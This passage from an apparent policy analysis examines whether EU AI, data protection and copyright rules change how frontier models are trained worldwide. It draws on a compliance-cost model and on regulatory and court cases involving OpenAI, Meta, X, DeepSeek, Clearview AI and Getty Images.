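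The choice changes if the rule arrives after the training run. The developer already has the non-compliant model, so it has to pay for a new run whether it sells the compliant model everywhere or only locally. In the invented example, G rises to $1.2 billion and S to $1.05 billion, while F falls to the cost of keeping two finished models in service, say $10 million. Selling the new model only locally is now the cheapest way to comply, at about $1.06 billion, and the developer leaves if the market is worth less than that to it. Had the same data rule come a year earlier, it would have changed the model for everyone. Frontier developers replace their models so often that many would offer a filter in the meantime and promise to follow the rule in the next model. A regulator that wants to influence pretraining therefore does better to settle its rules early than to order changes to models already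 on sale.

Rules on pretraining data spread only if they are fairly cheap to follow. Dropping one set of websites may hardly affect a developer, but dropping a large share of its books or code could put it behind competitors that keep them, and it would then lose customers in every country. Suppose this raised the worldwide cost to $3 billion and the local cost to about $225 million. The cheapest option would then be a second run for the regulated market, at about $1.2 billion in all.

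Post-training is easier to divide, because a regional version can share its pretrained model with the main one. The developer still has to test both versions, reserve chips for each, and repeat the work for every new release. F might be tens of millions of dollars, and it is probably rising with spending on reinforcement learning. Developers can limit F by doing most of the post-training once and adding a short regional stage, as long as the rule only concerns behaviour that a short stage can change.

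Developers can vary deployment controls by country very cheaply. Their software already detects a user's approximate location, and companies that have built geofencing for one country can reuse it for the next. Siegmann and Anderljung list existing differentiation of this kind among the factors that weaken the Brussels Effect.

Documents differ from all of these because their cost is almost entirely fixed, so G and S are nearly the same, and even a tiny F makes it cheaper to write one set for the whole world. The same applies to safety tests, since a developer that tests a model for Europe has also tested the model it sells in Brazil. Procedural duties therefore spread easily but need not change how anyone trains a model. Rules on training data can change training, and making a separate version to comply with them is expensive, but developers resist these rules most. A rule on what the model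 says is usually the easiest to confine to one country.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out how the choice affects the developer's reputation. Siegmann and Anderljung mention Nestlé, which critics attacked for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries than in Europe. They expect AI companies to be especially vulnerable to such criticism, because journalists follow them closely and their own staff protest. A developer that protected only French teenagers from harmful advice would have to justify that to parents in Ohio, which adds to F. Reputation can also lower G. Buyers in Australia and New Zealand treat the CE mark, the label for products that meet EU safety rules, as a sign of quality. If customers felt the same about AI, applying a European rule everywhere might even pay for itself.

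A developer may also not know what the law requires. If its lawyers cannot tell whether a filter will satisfy the regulator, they cannot tell whether F is $10 million or $1 billion. The developer can then launch elsewhere first and in Europe some months later, losing part of P instead of all of it. Lancieri and colleagues report that Apple and Meta held back new AI models from Europe, citing unpredictable rules.

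The threat to leave is useful to a company even if leaving would lose it money. Suppose P is $2 billion and G is $200 million, but the company expects the government to soften the rule if it stays out for three months. Staying out might then be the better choice. A government can bargain too, by accepting a cheaper fix than the rule's text seems to require. Lancieri and colleagues describe companies playing governments off against each other, as when technology firms cited the innovation race to press California's governor to veto an AI safety bill in 2024.

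P also depends on what competitors do. A developer that is the only one to leave a market may lose its customers there for good, while one that leaves along with all its competitors can expect to get many of its customers back. In a market with few sellers, companies may also choose the same way of complying so that none is at a disadvantage. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that this helps explain why Google and Facebook both applied the EU's 2016 code on illegal hate speech worldwide.

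Finally, a company can break the rule. The formula has no term for this, but Lancieri and colleagues list evasion as an option alongside complying and withdrawing. If the possible fine is $1 billion and a filter costs $60 million in total, breaking the rule is cheaper on average when the developer thinks the chance of a fine is below 6%. This calculation leaves out damage to the company's reputation and any order to stop selling, and most large companies are more cautious than it assumes. But doubt about enforcement has the same effect as a smaller fine, and it affects every stage of training.

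### What researchers predicted

Siegmann and Anderljung published their analysis in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, when the AI Act was still a proposal with no chapter on general-purpose models. They thought a de facto Brussels Effect was likely for parts of the Act, particularly for the "high-risk" systems sold by large American companies. The Commission's own studies estimated that high-risk systems made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the effect for requirements on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. They expected little from outright bans, which remove a product from the market instead of changing it, or from notices telling people that they are talking to a machine, which a company can show only to Europeans.

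Siegmann and Anderljung's prediction for frontier models was more conditional. They thought there could be a de facto effect for "foundation models", the large pretrained models behind many products, if complying required fundamental changes to the models and the market for high-risk systems grew a lot. The first condition is the same as a high F. It has probably held less often than they allowed for, because the Act's final duties on general-purpose models are mainly to document, test and reduce risks, and a developer can meet most of them without fundamentally changing the model.

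Josephson asked the same question about three kinds of rule that California might adopt, and estimated the chances for each. A rule on training data would have about an 80% chance of a worldwide effect, because the data comes at the start of development and a developer can't tell which of billions of web pages a Californian wrote. But Josephson's rule would require certain safety features in any model trained on Californians' personal information. A developer could not avoid triggering the rule, but if the required feature were a filter, the developer could switch the filter on only in California. The 80% seems reasonable for a rule about which data a model is trained on, but too high for a rule that uses the data to trigger another requirement.

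Josephson gave a rule triggered by computing power only about a 20% chance, for two reasons. A developer could fork late, saving a copy of the model before the run crossed the threshold, then sell that copy in California and the fully trained model everywhere else. California also showed little interest in regulating large models. Both reasons look weaker now. A copy of a frontier model saved before the EU's threshold would have had only about seven hours of training on a site like Colossus 2, and nobody would buy it. California has since passed SB 53, which applies above 10^26 operations, or about three days on the same site. The low estimate may still turn out right for a different reason: the duties these thresholds trigger are mostly procedural, and a developer can apply them worldwide without training anything differently.

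For risk-based rules like the EU's, Josephson again estimated about 80%. The estimate mostly follows Siegmann and Anderljung's reasoning, so the two forecasts are not independent evidence. Josephson adds that a Californian version would reinforce the European one.

The clearest prediction about frontier models came after legislators had settled the Act's text, in the Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024). The American advocacy group thought large American firms would probably stay in Europe and follow most of the Act at home too. Many of the Act's requirements concern work before or during training, so a firm that wanted to avoid them outside Europe would have to train twice. The group thought firms might save a little by limiting incident tracking and cybersecurity standards to Europe, but probably not enough to justify running two processes. The only reason it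 saw to make separate products was that the required evaluations might delay launches, which it called a "tenuous incentive".

The conclusion is plausible, but the argument about training twice supports only part of it. A firm can document its training methods for the AI Office, and not for anyone else, without a second training run. The argument works for requirements that change the training data, mainly the duty to respect copyright holders who opt out of having their work used. The Center for AI Policy expected firms to comply with this duty worldwide, but added that American firms were already preparing to spend more on licensed data whatever the EU did. If so, the worldwide change might have happened without the European rule.

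### Objections to the predictions

Some critics accept that the AI Act will spread but doubt that this is good. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) trace the Act's weak protection of rights to the EU's limited powers. The EU cannot base a general law on fundamental rights alone, so it wrote the Act as a market law modelled on product safety rules, which define risk as the likelihood of an accident multiplied by its severity. This definition works for faulty products, but Almada and Radu argue that it works badly for rights, because some harms to rights are hard to measure and others build up from many small acts. Governments that copy the Act will copy this weakness, and the EU may then find it harder to correct through treaties.

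The Act states many requirements in abstract terms, so companies decide what they mean in software. If a developer turns "reduce the risk" into a particular data filter or way of scoring answers in training, and then sells one model everywhere, its reading of European law becomes the worldwide standard. Almada and Radu add that large systems are slow to change, so a mistaken reading can last. They were writing mainly about high-risk systems, but the Act leaves developers of frontier models at least as much discretion. The Act could therefore affect models worldwide while leaving Europe little say over what that effect is.

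Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that the EU will set a worldwide standard in the first place. Crum's alternative is "experimentalist governance", a theory by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin in which several governments tackle a common problem without knowing what works, watch each other's results, and borrow selectively. Crum gives three reasons why AI fits this better than privacy did:

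1. The risks of AI are more uncertain than those of earlier digital technology.
2. Companies benefit from regulation that makes people trust their products, so it isn't only a burden to them.
3. The market may not end up in the hands of a few giants.

The Act itself, Crum finds, is largely procedural and open-ended, which is what one would expect if its authors were still learning.

The description of the Act seems right, and it supports the view that procedure spreads most easily. The third reason is weak for frontier models because a handful of companies train nearly all of them, though it may hold for the thousands of products built on top. Experimentalism also explains more about governments than about developers. A company that has to choose training data in March can't wait for regulators to compare their results, and it will use the same calculation whether the rule is provisional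 or final. An open-ended rule does, however, make the developer less certain about F, which makes delay more attractive.

Lancieri and colleagues make the most developed case against a worldwide effect, by treating regulation as a game that governments and companies play in rounds. A government regulates conduct on its own territory. Companies then comply, move the regulated activity elsewhere, or withdraw, and the government decides whether to tolerate the evasion or extend its law abroad. Once many governments play at the same time, the game can end in any of four ways:

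- *Multiple local regimes*: countries keep different rules, and companies adapt cheaply to each, as they do with consumer protection.
- *Harmonisation*: governments agree on common rules because differences cost too much.
- *Unilateral imposition*: companies adopt one strict government's rules everywhere. This is the Brussels Effect.
- *Fragmentation*: governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost in lost scale.

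The outcome depends on how much governments disagree and how much companies gain from selling a single product. A Brussels Effect requires both large gains from scale and other governments that don't mind the rule. No government felt strongly about Apple's old connector, but Lancieri and colleagues think governments care far too much about AI, as a matter of national security and economic power, to let Brussels set the rules. They predict fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation. The decision formula omits opposition from other governments. If the United States penalised its companies for applying a European rule to Americans, G would rise steeply, and companies that had found it cheapest to follow the rule everywhere would follow it only in Europe or not at all.

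Mok, in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, adds that many countries now want their own language models, trained on local languages and cultures, and that American and Chinese industrial policy favours domestic firms. Mok still thinks the size and openness of the European market count in Europe's favour.

The prediction of fragmentation looks stronger for the parts of a model that cost little to adapt for each country than for pretraining. Governments that want different answers about elections or history can get them through filters and local post-training, and companies have little reason to refuse. Lancieri and colleagues expected the main shortage in AI to shift from chips to good data, which governments can restrict more easily. But in 2026 computing is still very scarce, as Anthropic's bill for short-term capacity shows, and a developer with too few chips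 will be reluctant to use them for a second pretraining run for one region. A government that insists on different pretraining data, against the wishes of other governments, is more likely to go without the model than to get its own version.

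## Data protection law and the choice of training data

Regulators began applying the GDPR to AI training in March 2023, more than two years before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect. Data protection cases are therefore the longest record of what happens when governments without domestic frontier training try to change what models are trained on.

### Why training needs a legal basis

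Under the GDPR, personal data means any information about a person who can be identified, directly or by combining it with other information. This includes signed blog posts, photographs of people and names in court reports, even if they are public. Collecting such data, storing it and training on it are forms of "processing", and each needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6.

Consent is the best known of these legal bases. It can work for a developer's own users, but no developer can ask everyone mentioned on the web. Developers therefore mostly rely on "legitimate interest", which Article 6(1)(f) allows if they pass a three-part test. The developer must pursue a real and lawful interest, which can be commercial. It must need the data for that purpose, so that no less intrusive method would work about as well. And the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. The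 third part is the most disputed because it depends on what people could reasonably have expected, and somebody who posted holiday photographs on Facebook in 2009 presumably didn't expect them to be used to train a chatbot.

When a company relies on legitimate interest, Article 21 of the GDPR gives people a right to object. They have to give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it shows compelling grounds, so the right as written is weaker than an opt-out. In practice, regulators have pushed developers to offer a simple form that asks for no reasons, and to offer it before training starts, because nobody can reliably remove one person's posts from a trained model.

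Sensitive data is a harder problem. Article 9 bans the processing of data that reveals someone's health, religion, politics or sexual orientation, with a few exceptions, and legitimate interest isn't one of them. Any large web crawl contains a lot of this data. Read literally, the article would rule out most pretraining as developers now do it, but no regulator has tried to enforce it that way.

### What regulators can do about a model trained unlawfully

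In September 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises most of the large American technology companies in Europe, asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a common position. The board, on which the national authorities sit together, answered in December with Opinion 28/2024. One of the Irish questions was when an AI model counts as anonymous (EDPB, 2024), which matters because the GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data.

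The Board rejected the argument that a model is always anonymous because it holds only numbers. Regulators must assess each model, and Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* explains that they look at how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it. For the model to count as anonymous, that likelihood must be insignificant for both deliberate attacks and ordinary questions. Few frontier developers could easily prove this. Researchers led by Milad Nasr at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print real people's contact details from its training data.

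The Board applied the usual three-part test for legitimate interest and listed measures that can tip the balance in the developer's favour. Developers can skip websites that refuse scraping, leave out risky categories of source, or, as CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* notes, offer an opt-out from the start. Most of these measures affect the choice of data, but developers can choose among them to pass the test.

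The Board then considered what happens to a model whose developer broke the law in training it. Velli (2024) sets out its three scenarios:

- The model still contains personal data and the same company deploys it. The regulator decides case by case whether the original breach makes the deployment unlawful too.
- The model still contains personal data and another company deploys it. That company should have checked how the developer trained the model, for example whether a regulator had already found a breach.
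- The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it. The breach then doesn't affect the later use, as A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains, provided the deployment itself involves no personal data.

A regulator may order a developer to erase a model. Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024) lists possible measures ranging from a fine or a temporary limit on processing to erasing part of the dataset, the whole dataset, or the model itself. Whether erasing the model is justified depends on the facts, and the measure must be proportionate. One factor is whether the developer could retrain the model instead.

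That condition makes erasure unlikely for a frontier model. A regulator would have to explain why a blog post that should never have been in the data justifies destroying a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, when it could impose a fine and require a filter instead. The third scenario also gives developers a reason to focus on stopping a model from revealing personal data rather than on collecting less of it. That may protect people reasonably well, but it moves compliance from the start of development to the end.

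### Italy and ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. One reason it gave was that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train models. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. In April the Garante listed its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain its training to the public, stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training, let people object to the use of their data (including people who had never used ChatGPT), and check users' ages.

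ChatGPT returned on 28 April. OpenAI now relied on legitimate interest and gave Europeans an objection form. A few days earlier, it had also let all users opt out of having their conversations used for training, which changed what it could train on worldwide. The Garante's order was probably one cause, but business customers also wanted this control because they worried about staff pasting confidential documents into the chatbot. OpenAI did not change its existing models. It told the Garante that correcting false statements about people inside a model was technically impossible for the time being, and the Garante accepted deletion on request.

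The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' data "without having an adequate legal basis", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The other breaches included failing to report a data leak and to verify ages, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI called the decision disproportionate and appealed.

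The Court of Rome suspended the Garante's decision against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it, including the fine and the campaign, on 18 March 2026. The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, it found that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI, but did not find the company innocent. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main European office in one member state answers to that state's regulator for processing that crosses borders. OpenAI had no such office when ChatGPT launched or when the Garante first acted. It made its Dublin company responsible for European users in February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision.

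So the one formal finding that a frontier developer had trained without a legal basis no longer stands, and the court never considered whether it was correct. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". That count leaves out the €5 million fine that the Garante imposed in 2025 on Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, but Luka isn't a frontier developer. The court's ruling also shows that a company can change its regulator by opening an office. A developer with no establishment in the EU can face any of the national authorities there, while one headquartered in Dublin faces mainly the DPC.

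### Ireland and X

X, Elon Musk's social network, began using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok in May 2024. Many users did not get a setting to opt out until July. On 8 August Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) applied to the Irish High Court for an urgent order, the first time it had used this power as lead regulator. X agreed the same day to suspend its use of posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. In September it made the commitment permanent, and the DPC dropped the case.

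This is the clearest example of a European regulator taking data out of a frontier developer's training material, and it took about a month. But the commitment covered only one batch of posts from a particular period, and it did not require the developer to retrain or withdraw any model already trained on them. It also did not settle whether X could train on Europeans' posts in general. The DPC opened a formal inquiry into that question in April 2025, separate from its later inquiry into the sexualised images that Grok produced. The training inquiry still had no final decision in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's count.

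### Meta in Europe and Brazil

Meta told its European users in May 2024 that it would soon train AI models on adults' public posts, photographs and comments on Facebook and Instagram, citing legitimate interest as its legal basis. People could object, but the form was hard to find and asked them for a reason. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries. Meta paused the plan on 14 June at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). It said that without local data it could offer Europeans only a "second-rate experience", and it delayed its AI assistant in Europe.

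Meta announced in April 2025 that it would resume training, and it started on 27 May with a simpler objection form, clearer notices, a longer warning period and steps to remove identifying details. The DPC had asked for such improvements and required a report on how well they worked. Meta said it would exclude private messages and minors' accounts.

On 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia an injunction to stop Meta from training on users' public posts. On a preliminary assessment, the judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative. They noted that Meta would use only posts that search engines could already find, and that users could object or make their posts private. They also rejected the argument that Meta was combining data across services in breach of the DMA. They read Article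 9's ban on processing sensitive data as applying to public posts only once the person concerned asked for the material to be removed. In August the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein refused a similar request from a Dutch foundation because it saw no urgency. Both rulings came in fast-track proceedings, so they are weaker precedents than judgments after a full trial, but Meta's training went ahead.

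The pause lasted nearly a year. Meta trained its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, partly on public posts from Facebook and Instagram, presumably without those of EU users. Since the end of May 2025, Meta has excluded only private messages and the posts of minors and of people who objected.

Brazil got a faster result than Europe while threatening smaller fines. On 2 July 2024 its data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilians' posts or face a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. The fine was trivial for Meta, but it complied and also switched off some of its AI features in Brazil. The ANPD lifted the order on 30 August after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the objection form and, for the time being, leave out the data of people under 18. As in Europe, the result was a delay, an exemption for children and an easier form. LinkedIn also stopped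 training on British users' data in September 2024 after the British regulator raised concerns, and resumed with an opt-out in November 2025.

### Italy and South Korea against DeepSeek

The Garante could act alone against DeepSeek because the company had no European office. After the Garante ordered DeepSeek on 30 January 2025 to stop processing Italians' data, the company's app disappeared from the Italian app stores, though many users could still reach its website. There is no sign that the company changed its training. It had also published the weights of its models, so Italian companies could go on using them on computers that DeepSeek did not run.

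South Korea got more from DeepSeek. The company appointed a local representative, admitted that it had paid too little attention to South Korean law, and suspended new downloads of its app on 15 February. The Personal Information Protection Commission then found that DeepSeek had sent users' questions without consent to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and had given users no way to keep their questions out of training. DeepSeek added an opt-out and stopped the transfers, and the Commission told it to delete the questions it had already sent. Downloads resumed on 28 April. Again the change concerned what users typed into the chatbot, and the regulator did not require changes to the pretrained model.

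The same Commission had made a more ambitious attempt in 2024, after it inspected the services of several developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. It found that some had not done enough before pretraining to remove resident registration numbers, the thirteen-digit identity numbers that South Koreans hold for life. It recommended better filtering, which developers can apply to scraped data, and planned to send them the addresses of web pages where such numbers had leaked. These were only recommendations, and it's hard to tell from outside how far the developers followed them.

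### Clearview AI, a company with nothing to seize

In the cases so far, the companies wanted users in the jurisdiction. Clearview AI, the American face-search company, is useful as a comparison because it doesn't. Its customers, mostly police forces, upload a picture of a face and search its collection of scraped photographs for others of the same person. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) gives the size of the collection as more than 60 billion images, by the company's own count. Five European regulators have fined it:

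| Regulator | Announced | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20m |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5m |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20m |
| France | October 2022 | €20m |
| France, for failing to obey | May 2023 | €5.2m |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5m |

The EU fines add up to almost €96 million. Clearview has ignored them and carried on, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*. Regulators also ordered it to stop collecting data and delete what it had. The Dutch authority attached four orders to its decision, each with a further penalty for non-compliance, according to the EDPB's summary. Clearview's lawyer called the Dutch decision unenforceable, and so far this seems right in practice. The company has no office or customers in the EU, so regulators there have nothing they can readily seize or shut down. In October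 2025 noyb tried another route and filed a criminal complaint in Austria, which exposes Clearview's executives to prosecution if they travel.

In Britain, the dispute is still about whether the data protection regulator, the ICO, had the power to act. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that it did not, because Clearview served foreign police forces. The Upper Tribunal disagreed in October 2025. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the judges held that Clearview's processing related to monitoring people in the UK and that its foreign government clients did not put it beyond British law. They sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine was justified. Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026.

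*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the three questions before the court, based on a summary by Privacy International, a charity that intervened on the regulator's side. The judges must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour, whether its processing "relates to" monitoring by its clients, and whether work for foreign states is exempt. If they answer yes to the first, the appeal fails. The second may matter more for AI developers, because their customers could use a language model to monitor people even if the developers do not. No judgment had appeared by early December, more than four years after the fine.

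### What can be sorted by country

Clearview gave both a legal and a practical reason for not obeying the French order. Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* reports that the company said it couldn't tell which people in its database lived in France. In the British case, Clearview has argued that a deletion order could end its business, according to Burt (2026) in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. The first claim would explain the second, because a company that can't pick out British faces can obey only by deleting everybody's. Clearview had an incentive to exaggerate the difficulty, but a photograph doesn't show where its subject lives, and a page of text often doesn't either.

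X and Meta had no such difficulty, because a social network can identify an account's country from its settings, phone number and internet address. It can then exclude all posts from EU accounts before training starts by adding one condition to a database query. The ChatGPT and DeepSeek opt-outs also work by marking an account. All the confirmed exclusions in these cases concern data linked to accounts.

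A developer can only guess where the people in scraped data live. Removing every website based in France would delete a Paris museum's English pages but keep a Lyon nurse's posts on Reddit. Removing text in French would also remove the writing of people in Quebec and Senegal. The developer can filter by content much better than by residence, for instance by deleting anything formatted like an identity number, as South Korea recommended. It can also honour a request from a named person to some extent, although people share names. But a content filter protects everyone in the dataset, because the developer doesn't know who lives where.

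In theory, the GDPR should have great power over pretraining because nobody can divide the data by country. Josephson expected a training-data rule to spread worldwide for this reason. If European regulators insisted on consent for scraped data, a developer would have to obtain it for the whole web or give up the European market. Regulators have instead accepted legitimate interest and negotiated over notices, filters and forms. That is probably realistic, since insisting on consent might have left Europe without frontier models, but it means that the GDPR has had its strongest effects on the data that developers can most easily do without.

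Unlike a filter on a chatbot, excluding users' posts from training changes the model for everyone. The GDPR protects the people in the data rather than the model's users, so a developer that leaves out Europeans' posts gains nothing by training a second version for American customers. The Meta pause arguably passes the strict test of influence, because a regulator's request led the company to change its training data and the resulting models went out worldwide. But the effect was probably too small for a user in Texas to notice, since one year of Europeans' posts is a small part of the data Meta had available, and the company continued to train on Texans' posts.

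### Has any regulator forced a retraining?

No regulator is publicly known to have made a developer retrain or delete a frontier model. The strongest measures against frontier developers have been suspensions, such as Italy's in 2023, Brazil's in 2024 and the one X committed to in the Irish court. In each case, the developer stopped using certain data but kept its existing models.

In 2021 the United States Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the face recognition models it had developed from users' pictures, and it has since imposed similar terms on a few other companies. These were small models, the companies agreed to settle, and the regulator was in the same country as the developer. A European authority acting against a frontier model would need to show that the training was unlawful, defend the order as proportionate, and survive an appeal on jurisdiction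 like the one OpenAI won. The Italian case took three years from the first order to the annulment. OpenAI replaced the models several times in that period, so an order to delete them would have come too late to matter much unless it also covered their successors.

Some effects may never have become public. For example, a developer's lawyers may have vetoed a dataset of medical forums because of Article 9 of the GDPR. Companies mention filters for personal information in their technical documents, but it would be hard to show that the GDPR led to these filters, because a model that outputs strangers' phone numbers is bad for business everywhere.

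### The proposal to ease AI training

While these cases were under way, the EU began to change the rule at issue. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to its digital laws. It would add Article 88c to the GDPR, stating that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI.

The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, at first explicitly opposed the article in a draft from 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. A June draft still omitted it and left much of the reform to explanatory recitals and guidance from the EDPB, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). But on 21 October the Council agreed a negotiating position that contains the article, now numbered 88bis.

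According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the text would let a company process personal data to develop or run an AI model on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. The company would still have to balance its interest against those of the people concerned. Safeguards and the right to object would apply to all AI processing, whatever legal basis the company chose. Sensitive data could be present in the training material only as an incidental residue, and a company that found any would have to delete it. If deletion was technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

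Critics read the same clause very differently. noyb's *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies* (2026) argues that the law would automatically assume that the company's interest is stronger, and that the safeguards only repeat duties that already apply. Cornelißen and noyb disagree over whether the third part of the test, the balancing, would remain a real obstacle. If Cornelißen is right, a regulator could still stop a particular use of data as excessive, but on noyb's reading it could hardly ever do so. noyb's argument about the safeguards has some merit, since the right to object already covers all processing based on legitimate interest.

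The two sides also give different accounts of the vote. According to noyb, Germany backed the change, while Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Both may be true, because the package also covers cookies, trade secrets and reports of data breaches, and the German objections that Rudl and Cornelißen describe concern those other parts.

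Developers already rely on legitimate interest, as Cornelißen notes, so the clause would mostly write their practice into law, but it could still weaken the regulators. X and Meta gave way quickly in 2024, presumably partly because they couldn't be sure of winning, and a clear permission would remove much of that doubt. The provision on sensitive data would have a more direct effect on how developers comply. It would let a developer meet the GDPR's strictest rule about training material with an output filter if it could show that removing the data from the model was impossible, which it nearly always could for a finished frontier model.

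None of this is law yet. The Council can't start negotiating the final text until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found the camps in Parliament still far apart in early October. Until the law changes, developers that train on Europeans' data have to work with the existing articles and the Board's opinion.

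## Copyright law and the disclosure of training data

The GDPR can cover training that a developer does abroad, but copyright law depends on where the copying happens. Training involves copying because a developer has to download and store a book or photograph before the software can learn from it. Poesen (2025), in *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI*, finds the default rule in Article 8(1) of the Rome II Regulation, the EU law that decides which country's law applies to many cross-border disputes. Under that rule, training is governed by the law of the country where it takes place. If a developer in Virginia copies a Lisbon novelist's books, the novelist's complaint therefore falls under American law, and the developer can argue that training is fair use.

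European copyright law covers little frontier training because nearly all of it takes place in the United States and China. Rightsholders have tried to get around this in court by arguing that the finished model or its answers contain copies of their work, and that some of the copying therefore happens in Europe. EU legislators have instead made having a copyright policy a condition of selling a model in the EU.

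### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in the English High Court. It alleged that Stability had copied millions of its pictures for training. By the trial Getty accepted there was no evidence of training in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, and it dropped that part of the case. The judge wanted the order to show that the parties had "fought all the way to closing submissions" over these claims before Getty abandoned them, so that no one could later cite the case as a ruling on training, according to the transcript of the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*.

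Getty's remaining copyright claim relied on a rule about imported goods. Someone who knowingly imports pirated DVDs into Britain is liable even if they were made in a country that tolerates piracy, because the test is whether making them in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were an import of this kind (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). The argument would have solved the territorial problem by treating foreign training as if it had taken place in Britain.

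The judge rejected Getty's copyright claim over the model weights on 4 November 2025. The judge accepted that people can import something intangible, such as software, but held that the weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store any of Getty's photographs. In December the judge gave Getty permission to appeal. Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not contain an actual copy, Tobitt (2025) reports, and the judge thought the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Hogan Lovells still listed the appeal as pending in July 2026.

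If Getty wins, the ruling will matter more to developers that publish their weights than to those that keep them. Someone in Britain who downloads Stable Diffusion imports a copy of the model, but someone who sends questions to a model hosted abroad imports only the answers. OpenAI could probably keep selling access in Britain. A developer of open models would have to license the pictures it trained on, retrain without them, or try to block British downloads.

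### Copies in the weights and in the answers

A week after the Getty judgment, the Munich Regional Court took a different view of what a model contains. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced much of the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. The court concluded that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, and that a memorised text is a copy even when it is spread across a model's weights. It held that the EU's copyright exception for data mining did not cover such copies, and that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible for the lyrics in the answers. The judgment was open to appeal.

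Hacker (2026), in *AI in EU Law*, treats the London and Munich rulings as divergent. They do diverge, but the evidence also differed. The London judge found that the model's weights contained none of Getty's pictures, while GEMA could show the lyrics in the model's output.

The Munich court's reasoning could affect training because filtering the model's answers would not end the infringement. If the weights are an unlawful copy, OpenAI has to license the lyrics or build a model that has not memorised them. It might not have to exclude the lyrics from the training data, because models mostly memorise text that appears many times, and removing duplicates could be enough to prevent this. A developer that runs its models only on American servers could also argue that any copy in the weights is in America. If that argument succeeded, a German court could rule only on the answers, which a filter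 can fix.

Like Company v Google is the EU Court of Justice's first case on generative AI. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, claims that Google used its articles to train Gemini and to answer users' questions between June 2023 and May 2024. Its example is an article about Kozsó, a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Gemini, when asked for a summary, gave the measurements of a pool that the article never mentioned. The claim relies on an EU right, separate from copyright, that lets press publishers control the online use of their articles. A Budapest court referred the case in April 2025, and the EU judges heard it in March 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*).

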